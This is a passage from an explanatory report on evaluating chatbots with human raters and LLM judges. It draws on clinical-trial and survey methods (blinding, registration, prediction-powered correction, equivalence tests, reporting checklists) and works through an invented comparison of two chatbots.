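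Tiwari found that two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average of nine people's scores. Noisy raters can't explain these low correlations, because that average was almost perfectly reliable. Yet both judges were very consistent, giving exactly the same score three times in a row to 97.3 and 92.3 per cent of answers, so repeating a judge is a poor test of its accuracy. The two models also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with people, which suggests that they shared some errors. Both judges are weak by current standards, but agreement between stronger ones could mislead a developer in the same way.

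In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied simulated counselling sessions based on motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts and two model judges rated 120 sessions on six qualities. Three of them show how much the results varied:

| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth of insight | 0.37 | 0.31 |
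| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The experts agreed best on adherence, with a kappa of 0.79. If we treat that as a reliability, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.89 with a single expert. The judges' low figures must therefore come mostly from the judges. One likely reason is that they gave nearly everything high marks. For sessions written by GPT-5-Nano, their average adherence scores were 4.71 and 4.94 out of 5.

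The near-zero correlations for empathy are harder to interpret, because the experts also gave some systems almost perfect scores, so there was little variation for the judges to match. Still, a developer who validated one of these judges on progress would have no reason to trust its scores for adherence.

### Can a judge take a rater's place?

A developer can ask whether the judge does as well as another person would, instead of whether a correlation is high enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person did. Every rater has to score every item, so many crowdsourced studies can't use it.

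*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings of each, replaces one of the three with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the drop in alpha is significantly less than a tenth of the human disagreement, at the 5 per cent level. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, the disagreement is 0.60, so the judge may lower alpha by at most 0.06.

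The test often needs only about 100 items. Across 20 data sets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and data set, or in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method. On one set of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can identify a competent substitute for one rater.

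This test is less suited to supporting a claim of improvement. Omar and colleagues recommend it only when the human raters' alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their data sets that compare generated outputs by preference fell below that. A judge can also pass by sharing the raters' biases, which no test based on human ratings can detect by itself. A judge that scored each of B's conversations a quarter of a point too high would hardly change the panel's agreement, but it would make B's true lead of 0.25 look like 0.5.

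### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* uses human ratings to correct the judge instead of deciding whether to trust it. In a made-up extension of the invented study, it would work like this:

1. The judge scores 1,000 conversations with each chatbot. Its averages are 3.60 for A and 4.10 for B.
2. The developer picks 50 conversations with each chatbot at random, and people rate them.
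3. In this sample, people's ratings average 0.15 points higher than the judge's for A and 0.10 points lower for B.
4. The developer adds these differences to the judge's averages, which gives 3.75 for A and 4.00 for B. B's lead falls from 0.50 to 0.25.
5. The standard error combines the uncertainty in the judge's averages with the uncertainty in the corrections.

The correction works even if the judge is biased and the developer doesn't know why, but it is uncertain when the judge's errors vary a lot. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows that the method can be less precise than human ratings alone if the judge is poor or has scored too few items. A later version, PPI++, reduces this risk by giving a poor judge's scores less weight. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that even with unlimited judge scores, PPI++ relies heavily on the small human sample.

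Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the saving:

equivalent human sample = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of conversations that people rated, N is the number that the judge scored, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With 50 human-rated conversations and 1,000 judge-scored ones per chatbot, the results are:

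| Correlation (ρ) | ρ² | Equivalent human-rated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 62 |
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 81 |
| 0.77 | 0.6 | 116 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 208 |

Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge not worth using below about 0.2. If the developer had one rating per conversation, even a perfect judge would have a ρ² of only 0.2, so a low ρ² doesn't prove that the judge is bad, though the saving would still be small.

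Percentage agreement can exaggerate how many human judgements a model judge could replace. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a model judge matched people's choices between chatbots in 68 per cent of comparisons. If each chatbot won half the comparisons, that would be a correlation of about 0.37, and using the judge would help at most as much as collecting 16 per cent more human judgements.

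The human-rated conversations have to be a random sample. If the developer picks the interesting ones, the judge's errors on them may differ from its errors on the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method also assume that earlier results don't influence which comparisons people see next. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items per system and warns against using those same items to adjust the judge's instructions, because that would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are.

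Arawjo's analysis of 860 texts by students learning English, on four topics, shows why the correction matters. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47), but the average scores from six model judges did (p = 0.0002). In a random sample of 30 texts per topic, the judges' kappa with people was 0.66, which many researchers would find reassuring. After correction, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples, and the corrected difference was significant in 5 per cent of them, the rate expected if the topics do not differ.

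The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. In simulations with five-point scales, uncorrected tests gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores have little noise.

### More conversations, but no more people

Prediction-powered inference takes the human ratings as its standard. If all three raters like chatty replies and the judge doesn't, the correction will move the judge's averages towards the raters' taste. This removes the judge's errors relative to these raters, but not errors the raters share or preferences that set them apart from other users.

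Even a perfect judge would therefore do little for the invented study. Scoring 1,000 conversations per chatbot would almost eliminate the uncertainty that comes from having only 50, but leave the rater-by-system variation and the noise in the human ratings:

| Human ratings | Standard error without a judge | Standard error with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from 3 raters | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 300 from 30 raters | 0.137 | 0.105 |

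With three raters, B's lead of 0.25 would still be far from significant. With 30 raters, the judge would lower the p-value from about 0.07 to 0.02. A real judge would help less, but it would still make sense to recruit more people before using a judge to cover more conversations.

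## How do clinical trials and surveys handle the same problems?

Trials of antidepressants depend on ratings too. A clinician interviews each patient and scores their symptoms, and researchers compare the average scores between the drug and placebo groups. The Montgomery-Asberg scale (MADRS), for example, has ten items, each scored from 0 to 6. Clinicians often disagree about the same patient, and a drug's benefit may be only a few points. Medical researchers have worked on these problems for decades, while survey researchers have worked on how to learn about a large population from a sample.

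### Training and certifying raters

Before a trial, raters usually score recorded interviews, compare their scores with an expert's and learn rules for difficult cases. Some trials also require them to pass a test. *Manikin-based practice combined with scenario-based simulation for cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a protocol for a trial with school students, required two assessors to reach an ICC of 0.85 on ten videos. During the trial, the researchers have 5 per cent of the videos rated again and retrain the assessors if the ICC falls below 0.80. These later checks matter because raters' standards can drift and because ten videos give an imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.96 for an ICC of 0.85.

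*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009) describes a study in which two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day. Ten patients saw raters who were new to the scale, ten saw experienced raters, and ten saw experienced raters who had also trained to a common standard ("calibrated" raters). The intervals in the table are rough calculations:

| Raters | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
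|---|---|---|
| Experienced and calibrated | 0.93 | 0.76 to 0.98 |
| New to the scale | 0.77 | 0.33 to 0.93 |
| Experienced, not calibrated | 0.55 | about 0 to 0.86 |

The difference between the two experienced groups is probably not just luck, so the study is moderate evidence for calibration. It is weak evidence that experience alone makes raters less reliable than beginners, because chance could easily explain the difference between 0.77 and 0.55.

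The researchers also asked raters to explain their scores and looked for the main cause of each disagreement. In 39 per cent of cases, raters had attached different significance to the same observation. In 30 per cent they had learned different things by asking different questions, in 27 per cent they had used different criteria, and in 4 per cent they had noticed or remembered different things. Calibrated raters disagreed less often about criteria.

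### Rescoring recorded interviews

Training can't guarantee that raters follow the rules months later, so some trials have independent raters rescore recorded interviews. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) analysed 3,736 pairs of scores from five depression trials. In each pair, one score came from a clinician at the trial site and the other from an independent rater who had listened to the recording. The independent raters didn't know the clinician's score, the site or the stage of treatment.

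The ICC was 0.947, and 6.7 per cent of pairs differed by more than six points. Clinicians who often disagreed with the independent raters were retrained by telephone. Almost all improved, but three who didn't were dropped from the trials.

This is good evidence that two people can score the same interview consistently. Scores from two separate interviews would probably agree less well, because the clinicians might ask different questions. The evidence that retraining helps is weaker, because raters selected for unusually poor agreement tend to look better next time by chance alone, and there was no comparison group. Targum and Catania also worked for a company that supplied rescoring services.

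Better ratings should make a drug's effect easier to see, but the evidence is mixed. Khan, Faucett and Brown (2014), in *Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials*, compared four trials at one research centre. Two used structured interviews, which the centre taped and outside monitors appraised, and two used traditional interviews. The table shows how far MADRS scores fell:

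| | Structured and taped | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 11.5 points | 5.4 points |
| Antidepressant | 13.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Advantage of the drug | 2.0 points | 8.3 points |

The drug's advantage was much smaller in the trials with stricter interviews. However, those trials had sicker patients, and the four trials had only 148 participants in total. The two advantages differ by 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. The study supports the researchers' advice to test new rating methods before adopting them, but it doesn't show that stricter interviews hide real effects.

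### What unreliable ratings cost

*A pilot randomised controlled trial to assess the feasibility and acceptability*, a study of a therapy for older adults with bipolar disorder, includes a sample-size calculation for a larger trial. That trial would need 302 patients to detect a difference of 3 points on the Hamilton depression scale with 90 per cent power, if the standard deviation is 8.

Suppose those 8 points reflect only real differences between patients. Rating errors then add further scatter, and because of attenuation the required sample is 302 divided by the reliability:

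| Reliability of one rating | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 302 |
| 0.93 (experienced and calibrated) | 325 |
| 0.77 (new to the scale) | 393 |
| 0.55 (experienced, not calibrated) | 550 |
| 0.20 (as in the invented study) | 1,510 |

In practice, the 8 points already include some rating error, so the absolute sample sizes are too high. The ratios between them still hold: a fall in reliability from 0.93 to 0.55 raises the required sample size by about 69 per cent. Müller and Szegedi (2002), in *Effects of Interrater Reliability of Psychopathologic Assessment on Power and Sample Size*, recommend basing these calculations on measured reliability instead of assuming raters are perfect.

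Averaging several raters' scores is another way to reduce the effect of rater error. In *The improved Clinical Global Impression Scale (iCGI)*, Kadouri, Corruble and Falissard (2007) had psychiatrists rate short films of 30 patients with depression. Four psychiatrists worked independently. Another four worked in two pairs, each rating the film again after seeing their partner's score. Both methods took four ratings per film. The average of the four independent raters had an ICC of 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the measure, while the pairs' averages had ICCs of 0.69 to 0.86.

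By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two independent raters' scores would have had a reliability of 0.79 to 0.89, higher than the consulting pairs achieved on three of the four measures. With only two pairs, this is weak evidence that consultation lowers reliability. But it gives developers no reason to make raters reach a consensus, since averaging their separate scores would work at least as well.

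### Blinding

Some rating errors favour one treatment and bias a trial's result. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) shows that researchers can largely correct such a bias with a separate sample measured with both the flawed measure and an accurate one. The weaker the relationship between the two measures, the larger this sample must be. It's better to prevent the bias where possible.

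*Blinding* means withholding information about who received which treatment. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, credit Benjamin Franklin with its first use in an experiment. He blindfolded people so they couldn't tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular healing technique, and showed that it was a sham. Trials without blinding have usually reported larger benefits than blinded ones, although some investigations found no difference. Blinding is particularly important for subjective outcomes such as pain, and ratings of chatbots are subjective too.

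The label "double blind" doesn't make clear who was blinded in a trial. When researchers surveyed trial authors about 200 trials with that label, they found 18 different combinations of people who had been blinded. Hopewell and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state exactly who didn't know which treatment each participant received.

A developer can easily hide the names of chatbots A and B so that a name or a company's reputation doesn't affect the ratings, but raters may still recognise B by its style. Drug trials have a similar problem with blinding when side effects reveal who is taking the drug.

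### Naming the outcome in advance

Trial researchers name a *primary outcome*, the one that matters most, before they collect data, to avoid reporting only the most favourable of many results. Two checklists for trials were updated in 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items for the final report, and *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) covers the protocol, the document that sets out the plan.

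Researchers who name "depression" as a trial's primary outcome also have to specify the scale, how they will use each patient's score, how they will summarise the group and when they will measure the outcome. For example, they might specify the proportion of patients whose total MADRS score has fallen by at least half after eight weeks. Without similar details, a developer who had promised to measure "quality" could still choose between the mean rating and the share of 5s after seeing which one favoured B.

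*Registration* puts a trial's plan on a dated public record. Since 2004, a group of leading medical journals has considered only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. Registration became much more common, and there is evidence that it deters selective reporting, but it hasn't ended the practice. Researchers comparing registered plans with published papers have found important changes in outcomes, frequently in favour of significant results. Researchers should also state in the plan when they will check the results, since repeated checks can produce false positives.

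Journals that endorse CONSORT publish more complete reports. A review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials found that endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 checklist items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove CONSORT was the cause, and more careful journals may be more likely to endorse it. Complete reporting doesn't fix a badly designed trial, but it helps readers spot the flaws.

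### The smallest difference that matters

Trial researchers call the smallest worthwhile benefit the *minimal important difference*. The planned bipolar trial used 3 points on the Hamilton scale. *Collaborative care for depression in general practice*, another trial protocol, uses 4 points on a different scale with a standard deviation of 11. Both come to about 0.37 standard deviations, considerably more than the 0.25 that separates A and B. A difference of 0.25 could still matter for chatbots, because a small improvement that costs nothing and reaches millions of people can be worthwhile.

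One way to estimate the difference is to compare scores with something easier to interpret. Researchers might ask patients how much better they feel, then find the average change in score among those who feel slightly better. In a physical activity trial that Hopewell and colleagues cite, the target difference was instead equivalent to 30 minutes of walking a day. Researchers can also ask experts or use a fraction of the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation is convenient, but it describes how much scores vary rather than what people value.

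A developer could ask people who have used both chatbots whether they would switch to B. If people who rate B 0.1 points higher rarely say they would switch, but people who rate it 0.4 points higher usually say they would, the smallest difference worth detecting is between 0.1 and 0.4 points.

### Showing that a new system is no worse

Sometimes the developer only needs to show that B is about as good as A, perhaps because B is cheaper. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether B could be worse than A by more than a chosen margin. When 30 people supply the invented study's 300 ratings, the confidence interval for B's lead runs from about −0.02 to 0.52. B isn't significantly better than A, but it passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.1.

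An *equivalence test* also rules out B being better by more than the margin. The usual version runs one test in each direction, which is the same as checking that a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely within the margins. With independent ratings, a margin of 0.1 and an observed difference of zero, passing takes about 541 ratings per chatbot, compared with 768 for a 95 per cent interval. For 80 per cent power when the chatbots really are equal, the test requires about 1,700 ratings per chatbot.

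These tests have a weakness that ordinary tests don't share, because careless raters who give everything a 4 shrink the difference between systems and make two unequal chatbots look equivalent. Khan and colleagues describe a trial with remote raters in which escitalopram, an established antidepressant, did no better than a placebo. If that trial had compared escitalopram with a useless new drug, the two might have looked equally good. Trials can check for this by adding a placebo group. The deliberately bad chatbot that Ji and colleagues used to screen their workers could provide the same check in a rating study.

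### Standards for reliability studies

The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) date from 2011 and cover studies of how consistently people or instruments measure something. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, reproduce the 15 items:

| Part of the paper | What researchers should report |
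|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1. That they studied reliability or agreement |
| Introduction | 2. The measuring instrument; 3. the population of things or people rated; 4. the population of raters; 5. earlier evidence and the reason for the study |
| Methods | 6. How they chose the numbers of raters, items and repeated ratings; 7. how they sampled; 8. the rating procedure, including blinding; 9. whether raters worked independently; 10. the statistical analysis |
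| Results | 11. The actual numbers of raters, items and repeated ratings; 12. the characteristics of raters and items; 13. reliability and agreement, with their uncertainty |
| Discussion | 14. What the results mean in practice |
| Extra material | 15. Detailed results, if possible |

*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018) shows why researchers should think about these items before collecting data. A student asked Gerke and colleagues for help with a study of arteries in which two raters had each examined 2,625 stains. The stains came from only five blood vessels in three patients, so, like the 300 ratings of A and B, they made the study look much larger than it was. A third rater had used a different technique and had rated each image only once, so nobody could tell whether the rater or the technique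 caused the different results. As far as Gerke and colleagues know, nobody ever reported the agreement analysis.

COSMIN, a separate set of standards for health measurements, distinguishes reliability from *measurement error*, the part of a score that doesn't reflect a true change in what the scale measures. Researchers can state this error in points on the scale. The five depression trials show why the distinction matters. In the table, the error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − ICC):

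| Visit | Standard deviation of clinicians' scores | ICC | Measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5.0 | 0.749 | 2.5 points |
| Start of treatment | 6.1 | 0.833 | 2.5 points |
| During treatment | 11.2 | 0.952 | 2.5 points |
| End of treatment | 12.1 | 0.966 | 2.2 points |

Raters' typical error hardly changed during the trials, although disagreements of more than six points were somewhat more common at screening. The ICC alone would make the raters seem much better by the end, but it rose mainly because patients had to be fairly ill to enter a trial, and then some recovered while others didn't. If a developer reports both the ICC and the typical error, readers can see whether a low ICC comes from poor rating or from conversations of similar quality. Pittelkow and colleagues are preparing a combined standard, GRRAS-COSMIN.

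### What survey researchers add

Trials seldom recruit patients at random from everyone with an illness, so their volunteers may not be typical, even though random assignment makes the comparison between treatments fair. Survey researchers define a population, such as everyone who used a chatbot last month, and then draw people at random from a list of its members so that each person has a known chance of selection.

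A large sample can still be unrepresentative. In 1936, the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. Its mailing lists overrepresented wealthier people, and those who replied differed from those who didn't.

Non-response can distort ratings of chatbots too. If half of a chatbot's users are satisfied, and 20 per cent of them answer a survey but only 10 per cent of the others do, two thirds of the answers will come from satisfied users. A comparison of two chatbots may still be roughly right if this happens with both, but if one of them asks for a rating only after it has completed a task, it will look better than it is. Researchers should therefore report, separately for each system, how they recruited people, how many they invited and how many answered. CONSORT's flow diagram does this for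 trials by showing how many patients entered each group, dropped out or were excluded. Missing answers are a particular problem when researchers ask people about themselves. In the bipolar pilot trial, 70 to 81 per cent of participants completed the self-report measures, compared with 86 to 90 per cent for measures scored by an observer.

Survey researchers also test questions before using them. In a *cognitive interview*, a respondent thinks aloud while answering, or explains the question in their own words. A developer might find that one person takes "helpful" to mean polite, and another that the chatbot solved the problem. Even a few interviews can reveal a misunderstanding like this, but they can't show how common it is.

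Labeling the points on a scale is another way to help raters interpret them the same way. Kadouri and colleagues wrote short descriptions of patients for each point on a seven-point severity scale, then asked six psychiatrists to put the descriptions in order. Two of them reversed the same pair, so the researchers reworded one description. With the new labels, the reliability of a single rating was 0.65 instead of 0.64 for the first set of films, and 0.80 instead of 0.70 for the second. Only the second improvement was significant, and different psychiatrists used the two versions, so the labels may have helped only a little.

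In the simulation in *The effect of number of rating scale categories*, reliability increased as the scale grew to seven points but hardly changed beyond that, even with 100 points. This makes it more likely that the reference answer, rather than the finer scale, produced the very consistent ratings in Santhanam and Shaikh's experiment.

Survey researchers often randomise the order of questions or answer options for the same reason that rating studies should randomise the order of conversations. They also use attention checks and look for implausibly fast answers and long runs of identical ones to spot careless respondents. Researchers should fix the rules for exclusion before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could, even unintentionally, dismiss raters who dislike B as careless.

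### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Clinicians who rate depression are all trying to measure how ill the patient is, though their scales don't fully agree on what that means. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* cites an analysis of seven depression scales that found 52 different symptoms, with an overlap of only 32 per cent. Even so, how depressed a patient is doesn't depend on which clinician does the rating, whereas a chatbot can actually be better for one user than for another.

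Suppose 60 per cent of users prefer chatty B by 0.5 points and 40 per cent prefer concise A by 0.125 points. On average, users then prefer B by 0.25 points, as in the invented study. If the developer trains raters to reward friendliness, they may all favour B by 0.5 points, and if the developer trains them to reward brevity, they may all favour A by 0.125 points. In either case the raters would agree closely, but their average would be wrong and would not show that users disagree.

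The causes of disagreement in the 2009 depression study show how much disagreement training might remove. Different criteria and interpretations accounted for 66 per cent of disagreements. These differences are mostly errors among clinicians, but many would be matters of taste among people saying which chatbot they would rather use. The other 34 per cent came from getting different information or failing to notice or remember something, which would be a problem in either kind of study.

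The objection is even stronger against replacing many raters with a few experts. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* suggests that 8 to 10 central raters could replace 60 to 75 raters at 30 trial sites. That could make a drug trial more reliable, because it removes differences between clinicians. In a study of users' preferences, the result would depend on the tastes of 8 to 10 people.

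Training and central rescoring are still useful for questions with a defensible right answer, such as whether a chatbot contradicted itself or recommended a dangerous dose. For preferences, training should explain the task without teaching people what to like, and rescoring can check only whether a rater seems to have read the conversation. Averaging independent ratings is still useful for preferences if the raters resemble the users. The survey methods are also still useful, because they aim to represent people's differences instead of removing them.

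Blinding, registration, a primary outcome, a smallest important difference and full reporting don't require raters to agree, so they apply to preferences as well as to facts. A non-inferiority test also applies to both, but an average can hide a group that the new system serves badly. If B passes the test overall but older users find it much harder to use than A, replacing A with B would make those users worse off.

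## What should a study report before it supports a claim of improvement?

Medical journals expect a trial report to state who took part, what the researchers measured and how certain the result is. Readers of papers on language systems usually get much less. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people had evaluated long passages of computer-written text. Dialogue was the most common task. The researchers looked for 20 details in each paper and gave credit for any mention, however brief. The table shows eight of them:

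| Detail | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 rated items, so the invented study of chatbots A and B is fairly ordinary in size.

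The coding was itself a small rating study, with modest agreement. Five people divided the papers among themselves after a test on only five papers. In that test, the three less senior coders matched the two leaders on 81 per cent of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Mei and colleagues also used their coding as the example in a sample paragraph showing how briefly a paper can describe a rating study. In that paragraph, they report 73 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

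The figure for instructions is probably the least certain. When a language model answered the same question for 125 of the papers, it matched the human coders only half the time, about as often as guessing would. The figures for confidence intervals and power analyses, in the bottom two rows, are more certain because the coders would have had to miss many of them to change the conclusion.

The share of papers in this kind of research that include human evaluation has also fallen. The researchers used language models to pick out papers on long texts from 9,172 conference papers. Their counts imply that 61 per cent of these included human evaluation in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 43 per cent in 2025. The number with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 to 872, but the total number of papers on long texts grew faster. The shares are rough, because about a fifth of the papers the researchers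 then checked by hand didn't qualify. A language model also looked for the reporting details in all 1,891 papers with human evaluation, and by its count reporting hardly changed over the three years.

### Datasheets and checklists

Researchers who want to report more can use the Human Evaluation Datasheet, an online form about the systems, the raters, the qualities they scored and the ethics of the study. Belz and Thomson (2025) describe the latest version in *HEDS 3.0*. It has questions on whether the researchers paid the raters, already knew them or acted as raters themselves. It also has fields for the method and result of a power calculation, and for agreement both between raters and between one person's repeated ratings.

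Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form after the design is final but before collecting any ratings, so that it can serve as a registered plan. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reprints 20 questions from an earlier version of the form and notes that researchers can answer most of them in advance. The form's designers admit that it takes time to complete, especially on first use. A more basic limit is that a study can be too weak to support its claim even when the form is complete, since the developer of A and B could fill in every field truthfully and still have only three raters.

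Conference checklists are shorter, and authors have to complete them. The checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, has five questions about human raters, covering instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval and demographics. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares this checklist and that of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, with 22 concerns about evaluation collected from 257 papers. The ACL checklist covers eight of the concerns, and the NeurIPS checklist covers six. Both include raters' instructions and pay, but neither has an item on statistical power or experimental design. An author could answer "yes" to all five ACL questions about raters without reporting how many raters took part.

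### Do checklists change practice?

The best evidence that a checklist helps comes from an earlier one about reproducibility. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the answers for 10,405 papers submitted to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Accepted papers reported eight of the ten details compared more often than a sample of 50 papers from 2018 did. However, other researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, whereas the later figures are authors' own answers, which tend to be optimistic. At NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they had supplied their code for 38.8 per cent of submissions, but the share fell to 27.7 per cent when a reviewer checked. Answers to the checklist also hardly changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement may have come quickly and then stopped.

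Some authors clearly don't take the questions seriously. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 3,214 published checklists from a 2025 conference. When authors answered "no" and had to explain why, about 45 per cent of the explanations were ten words or shorter, and some were blank. Length is a crude measure, because a short explanation can be perfectly good. Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5 per cent of checklists from the main part of the conference, authors said that a whole topic didn't apply to their paper and then answered "yes" to a question within it. (Jinnath and Zhao give 6 per cent for all checklists in their abstract, which doesn't fit their detailed results.)

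Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) note in *ACL Ready* that authors often fill out the ACL checklist at the last moment. By then it is too late to recruit more raters or hide the names of the systems from them. Since a checklist at submission can improve the description of a rating study but not its design, it would help to register a plan before the study starts, as clinical trial researchers do.

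### A standard graded by the claim

The standard proposed here is new, and no conference or journal requires it. It borrows from clinical trials and survey research, and its main idea is that smaller claims need less evidence. A pilot can reveal faults, such as a chatbot that forgets the user's name, and give rough estimates of how much scores vary. A claim about a fixed panel concerns only the people who did the rating. A general claim, which is about users or some other group larger than the panel, must meet the rules for a panel claim and some additional ones. A claim of equality must meet the rules for whichever group it concerns, plus one of its own.

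| Rule | Reason | What to report | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot** | | | |
| No winner | A few ratings can't settle a small difference | Faults, with examples, and estimates of variation | The developer announces a win after 20 conversations |
| **Fixed panel** | | | |
| Blinding | Knowing which system is new can change a rating | Who knew which system was which | One of the raters helped to build B |
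| One primary question | Every extra question is another chance of a false positive | The question, fixed in advance, and all other results | The paper includes only the scale on which B won |
| Confidence interval | Two averages don't show how uncertain the gap is | The interval and how the researchers calculated it | "4.00 against 3.75" and nothing else |
| Analysis by rater | One person's taste can decide the result | Each rater's gap between the systems | An average hides one rater's preference for A |
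| **General claim** | | | |
| Sample of raters | Three people's tastes may not be typical | The population, how raters were chosen and how many declined | The developer's colleagues stand in for customers |
| Planned sample size | A weak study misses real gains and exaggerates those it finds | The smallest difference worth detecting, the assumed variances and the power | The developer adds ratings until p falls below 0.05 |
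| Repeat with new raters | The first result may depend on one group or one day | Both results, whatever the second one is | B's lead vanishes and only the first study appears |
| **Equality** | | | |
| Equivalence test | A non-significant result may only mean too few data | The margin, fixed in advance, and the interval | "p = 0.40, so the systems are equally good" |

The table includes no minimum for agreement between raters. Researchers should report reliability, but a properly planned sample size already allows for low reliability. They should also publish the anonymous ratings with a code for each rater, so that others can repeat the analysis. Card and colleagues likewise recommend sharing the raw data.

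Repeating the study is the most demanding of these rules. Two studies with 72 raters each would be about as precise as one with 144, but the second can expose problems that affected only the first, such as a software fault or an unusual group of workers that day. The developer also can't choose the second study's analysis after seeing its data. The repeat is a stronger test if it uses new conversations.

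A repeat study can support the claim without being significant by itself. If B is truly 0.25 points better and each study has 80 per cent power, both will reach significance only 64 per cent of the time. A fairer criterion, also fixed in advance, requires B to lead again and the interval for the two studies combined to exclude zero. The second study usually gives a better estimate of the size of the improvement, because nobody selected it for being significant.

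### What the invented study can claim

The developer can't claim that B is better than A for users in general. The three raters aren't a sample of any defined population, nobody planned the sample size, and nobody repeated the study. When the calculation includes rater-by-system variation, the interval for B's lead runs from −0.18 to 0.68. The developer can't claim that the chatbots are equally good either, because that interval extends far beyond a reasonable margin such as 0.1.

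A claim about the panel is possible if the raters didn't know which chatbot was which and the developer chose the question beforehand. Suppose the three raters scored B higher than A by 0.60, 0.20 and −0.05 points. Each of these gaps has an interval of about 0.34 points either side, so only the first rater has a clear preference. The developer may then publish this sentence:

> Our three raters, who did not know which chatbot they were scoring, scored B an average of 0.25 points higher than A on a five-point scale (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.49). Only one of them clearly favoured B, and we do not know whether other people would.

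If the raters knew which chatbot was new, or the developer picked the question after seeing the scores, the study is only a pilot. The developer can still publish the two averages, but should call them pilot results and not claim that either chatbot is better.

### What the redesigned study would cost

In the redesigned study, 72 raters each score five conversations with each chatbot. The next table uses Finch and colleagues' median of 2.8 minutes per conversation and pay of about $20 an hour. It also adds ten minutes per rater for instructions and practice.

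| | Invented study | Redesigned study | Redesigned study and repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 3 | 72 | 144 |
| Ratings | 300 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Hours of rating | 14 | 34 | 67 |
| Hours of instruction | 0.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Total rater-hours | 14.5 | 46 | 91 |
| Pay | $290 | $910 | $1,820 |

Somebody also has to hold the conversations, unless the developer already has suitable ones from real users. At ten minutes each, the 240 conversations in one run would add 40 hours. Ten minutes is a cautious estimate, since experts talking to the simpler chatbots in Deriu and colleagues' study needed only about two to four minutes per conversation. The 40 hours don't include the developer's own time, and recruitment fees would be extra.

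The rating task can affect a study's total rating time more than the number of raters does. In Finch and colleagues' study, scoring every turn for eight qualities took 19.9 minutes per conversation, which would raise the rating time for one run from 34 hours to 239. Small panels can also be expensive. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, had five psychology experts each judge four replies to each of 100 posts. At the estimated 20 minutes per post, that comes to about 167 hours and $1,750. The redesigned study and its repeat would together take little more than half as many rater-hours, though experts' time is harder to get.

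### Is this too much to ask?

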